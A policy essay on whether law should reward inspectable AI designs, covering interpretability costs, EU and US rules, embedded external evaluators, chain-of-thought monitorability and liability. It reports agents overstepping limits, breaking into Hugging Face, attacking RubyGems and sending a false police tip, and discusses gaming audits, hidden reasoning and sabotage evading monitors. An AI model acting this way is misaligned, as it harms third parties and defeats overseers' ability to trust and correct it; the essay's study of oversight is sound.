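*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Near-complete understanding still seemed far off, while partial understanding had already proved useful, as in the Sonnet audit. The team now judges its methods by proxy tasks, measurable problems on which success should indicate progress towards safer AI. Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents these tasks as a way to work on safety problems with today's models.

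The team made this change because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reconstructed activations, but could not tell how useful that accuracy was. Proxy tasks were more informative: the researchers had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, objects that researchers who are rewarded for improving a metric will stop trying to understand the model. It also warns that tools which translate activations into words can report thoughts the model never had. The Sonnet audit supports part of this concern. Anthropic's behavioural tests were also a metric, and the score reached 0% while the problem remained. But researchers found the error by understanding the model better, and they did not need a complete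 account of the network to do so.

### When an inspectable design is worth its price

An inspectable design pays for itself if the harm it prevents is worth more than it costs. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d the increase in the chance that auditors find the flaw in time, compared with post-hoc tools alone, and H the harm the flaw would cause. The design is worthwhile if

p × d × H > extra cost

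Suppose an ordinary model costs $1 billion to train, p is 5% and d is 20 percentage points. The table's third column shows how large the harm would have to be. The last column shows how far behind a developer would fall by spending the same total on the inspectable model, if competitors' training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Training cost compared with an ordinary model | Extra cost | Harm needed to justify it | Delay |
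|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 times | $30 million | $3 billion | About a week |
| 1.4 times | $400 million | $40 billion | 3 months |
| 2.7 times | $1.7 billion | $170 billion | 9 months |
| 8 times | $7 billion | $700 billion | 18 months |
| 100 times | $99 billion | $9.9 trillion | 3.3 years |

At an overhead of a few per cent, a design such as gradient routing could be worthwhile even if it improved detection only slightly. At 1.4 to 2.7 times, the case depends on d, the number researchers know least about. AuditBench used only ordinary models, whereas a direct test would plant the same flaws in an inspectable model and an equally capable dense one, then give auditors the same budget for each.

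If an inspectable design costs at least eight times as much as a conventional one, post-hoc work is the better buy for a large general-purpose model. For a $1 billion model, the design would add at least $7 billion, and a tenth of that would pay for a very large auditing programme. The same multiple is much easier to accept on a small model, because it raises a $1 million cost to only $8 million. Developers could afford that for models that researchers study, or for a monitor with a narrow job.

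For decisions such as loan approvals, which often rely on a table of data, developers should try a simple model first. They would need a complex model and post-hoc tools only if the simple one were clearly less accurate.

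## Rules that would reward inspectable designs

Owners of fracture-critical bridges in the United States had to keep paying for hands-on inspections, which gave them a reason to prefer other designs. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States clearly makes an opaque model more expensive to own than a readable one. They mostly require developers to keep records or admit auditors, and a developer can do both with a model that nobody understands.

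### What current law asks of a design

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring inspectable designs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, to record events automatically as they run. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

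A log of inputs, outputs and times could probably satisfy Article 12 without showing how the system reached a decision. The effect of Article 13 will depend on technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them, and that regulators will presume a provider who follows them has complied. If a clear instruction manual is enough to meet the standards, an opaque model will cost no more to certify than a readable one. If the standards require evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, lenders will have a reason to use simple models, which often predict just as well from tabular data.

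General-purpose models come under other articles, and a voluntary EU code of practice describes how their developers can comply. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess risks, write safety reports and usually bring in outside evaluators. The code lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but developers can choose others.

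California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will require one every year from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audit will cover the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Illinois Act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

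| Rule | Must developers document? | Must they admit outside auditors? | Must people be able to understand the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | For some systems | In general terms |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes | Usually | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |

Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its testing plan without being able to explain the model it tested, so this kind of audit should cost about the same for a transparent model as for an opaque one. The state also may not see all the findings, since no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026).

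Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an inspectable design added only 3% to the cost of a $1 billion model, the developer would spend an extra $30 million. Fines of this size would rarely change a design, even if the law punished opacity.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two companies gave outsiders more access than these laws require. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had much the same access as the company's staff. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories,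 and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

One of those categories is information about model architectures. If a new model looped its layers hundreds of times before each token, METR's researchers could find out but might have to leave it out of their report. The public then wouldn't know that the model's written reasoning had become a weaker guide to its behaviour.

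OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, including whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

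Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

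Access during development can reveal problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Testing the final version of a model could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

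METR's early reports from inside Anthropic show the benefits and limits of access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the Risk Report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

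That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, which is easier to observe than a network's internal computation. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. But if the company doesn't know why a model behaved as it did, giving evaluators the same understanding won't explain the behavior to them. They may bring better tools or ask questions that employees overlooked, but they will still be examining a model that wasn't designed to be inspected.

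### Arguments for a duty to build readable systems

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with incidents that came to light in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a police department.

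METR's investigators examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions in the Hugging Face attack, and concluded that the main motive was probably to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. The actions alone might have fitted either motive. A court deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen might need to know the motive, though a model's written reasoning can leave out its real reasons.

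Taken literally, the principle would prohibit much ordinary progress. For example, better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor even when the architecture stays the same. A workable rule would have to limit how much scrutability developers may lose, or let them make up the loss with better tools.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose making interpretability a design constraint. Models would have separate modules, sparse connections and a limit on how many concepts each unit can represent. "Audit hooks" would keep permanent logs linking each decision to the circuits that produced it. An auditor could then check whether a hiring model relied on a protected characteristic, and repeat the check on the next version.

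In addition to legislation, certification bodies could require evidence from inside the model, insurers could examine the circuits that matter for safety, and buyers could require traceability in their contracts. An insurer that charged more to cover opaque models would create an incentive similar to the one that changed bridge design.

The technical part of the proposal is much less mature. If a permanent log records the wrong circuit, it only preserves the mistake, and researchers have already found that pruning can produce circuits that misrepresent the full model. Sengupta and colleagues recognise the danger of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story fails under scrutiny, and accept that the necessary tools and institutions do not exist at scale. They suggest that constrained models might remain just as capable, but this is optimistic for language models, where most designs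 that expose more of the computation have performed measurably worse.

### Banning an architecture or testing the result

Rules could also target the kind of reasoning that is hardest to read. Korbak and colleagues asked developers only to consider how their choices affect monitorability. Companies that follow a voluntary norm like this risk falling behind rivals that ignore it. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo examine what governments could do. They focused on architectures that replace written reasoning with vectors because vectors are so hard to interpret, as one of them explains in a forum post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*.

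A regulator could limit how many layers information may pass through before a model writes its next token. A limit of 200 would let a 100-layer model run its middle layers twice but not hundreds of times. The regulator could check a planned design against the limit before the developer spent anything on training. But the limit would not stop a model from writing in private shorthand or storing vectors in memory between sessions, and it could block a design that later proved easy to interpret.

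The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* begins with a proposal to regulate whether a model can be monitored, rather than ban neuralese, a nickname for reasoning in vectors. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if, even when pushed to do its best, it could not complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability technique that the company used in practice. A company whose model failed could improve the monitor or reverse the change that had made the model harder to read, so the rule would not favour any one method.

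According to a reply in the same discussion, this test comes too late. By then a company has paid for the training run, its staff want to release the model, and they can argue over whether the testers pushed the model too hard. Retraining with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial fix. The test also covers only the kinds of sabotage its designers thought of.

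Evidence against a new architecture may also take years to appear. Suppose that ordinary and looped models can both complete four-minute tasks without writing anything down, and that each new generation multiplies this task length by 1.5 for ordinary models and by 2 for looped ones. After one generation the lengths are 6 and 8 minutes, a difference that might be measurement error. After three they are 13.5 and 32 minutes, and by then the developer may have built its whole business on looping.

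Another participant thinks it would be easier to get a harmful design withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it. The person who raised the objection would combine a limit on architecture with published monitorability results that a third party has checked. This seems the better approach while the evidence is weak, because each rule covers some of what the other misses.

### Performance standards for auditability

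A performance standard would leave the design to the developer but require that auditors be able to find faults in the model. For example, an independent body could train hidden flaws into copies of a model and give a team a fixed budget to find them. Researchers have run trials like this on ordinary models, but they have not agreed on a pass mark or a set of flaws to use.

Small trials would also be unreliable. Suppose the standard requires auditors to find at least 16 of 20 flaws. If they have a 70% chance of finding each one, the model passes 24% of the time, and a developer allowed five independent attempts has a 74% chance of passing at least once. If they have an 80% chance, the rate the standard requires, the model still fails 37% of the time. Regulators would need many more flaws and a strict limit on retries.

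Developers could also train a model to talk readily about planted flaws, which would raise its score without making it easier to read. The body running the trial would therefore have to keep the planted flaws secret and replace them regularly. Even then, good results on planted flaws might not carry over to flaws that arise naturally in training.

### Extra review for opaque models

The closest equivalent to the bridge rules would let developers build opaque models but require more review of them. Auditors might examine a readable model once before release and an opaque one after every major round of training. The delay would matter more to a leading developer than the expense of the audits. If competitors' training compute grows fourfold a year, a one-month delay is equivalent to losing about 12% of compute. To avoid an extra month of review, a developer might accept a design that raised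 the cost of a $1 billion training run by up to $120 million. That would cover gradient routing but fall far short of the cost of weight sparsity.

Someone would have to decide which models count as opaque. Until there is a good measure of opacity, regulators could use easily checked facts, such as how many layers a model runs per token and whether its training penalised what it wrote in its reasoning. Developers would then design models to meet those criteria, even if that didn't make them easier to inspect. The bridge rules have the same weakness, since a three-girder bridge counts as redundant even if its girders share a fault. Rules that delay releases also work badly if competitors in other countries can release their models without waiting.

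### Liability

Courts could make opaque designs more expensive without defining opacity. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* (2025) explains that, in the United States, makers of defective products are strictly liable, however careful they were. For harm from a service, courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Mallesons' *Risks of gen AI* warns that a lack of explainability can itself have consequences under negligence and discrimination law.

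Opacity can protect a developer from liability, because an injured person may be unable to show what went wrong inside the model. In many US states, someone claiming a design defect must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed. This is often possible for a loan model, since a simple model may work as well, but very difficult for a leading language model. Lawmakers could shift the burden of proof by presuming a defect whenever a developer cannot explain a serious failure. Developers might respond with persuasive explanations that don't reflect how the model actually worked, so courts would need experts who could test them.

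Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose an inspectable design adds $400 million to training costs but lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. That would save society $1 billion on average, which justifies the expense. But a company that could pay only $20 billion in damages would save just $200 million, so it would choose the cheaper, opaque design. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could tell which models were safer.

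### The case against regulating design

The main argument against design rules is that lawmakers might require the wrong design. A law written in 2022 could have required softmax linear units, which Anthropic's researchers soon gave up on. In 2024 sparse autoencoders might have seemed the obvious choice, but by late 2026 there was good evidence that many ordinary neurons were readable without them. Even when the idea behind a rule is sound, flaws in the rule can take a long time to correct. American bridge rules, for example, recognised mainly one kind of redundancy for decades.

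Some uses do not need a readable model. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a computer checks every step, the proof is correct however the model found it. A readable model can still be unsafe if its owner uses it for the wrong task or ignores what auditors find. Developers might prevent more harm by spending money on security or monitoring than on an inspectable design.

An essay by Winter and Charlie Bullock recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need later, according to a summary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which Winter directs. LawAI also describes delaying a law with an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. In LawAI's export-control example, the AI system must have error rates of no more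 than 1% and cost no more than $10,000 for each model it checks.

Lawmakers could require inspectable designs only after one had passed blind trials while adding no more than a set amount to training compute, such as 5%. That would reduce the risk of mandating an immature method. But it would also give developers a reason not to fund the research that would bring the rule into force, so governments would probably have to pay for much of that research.

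The case for waiting is much weaker when developers withhold facts they already know. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* argues that only one of three kinds of opacity is technical, and that institutions sometimes cite complexity or secrecy to avoid accountability. Rules could require developers to tell regulators how many layers a model runs per token, or whether its training penalised its written reasoning, without committing anyone to a particular design.
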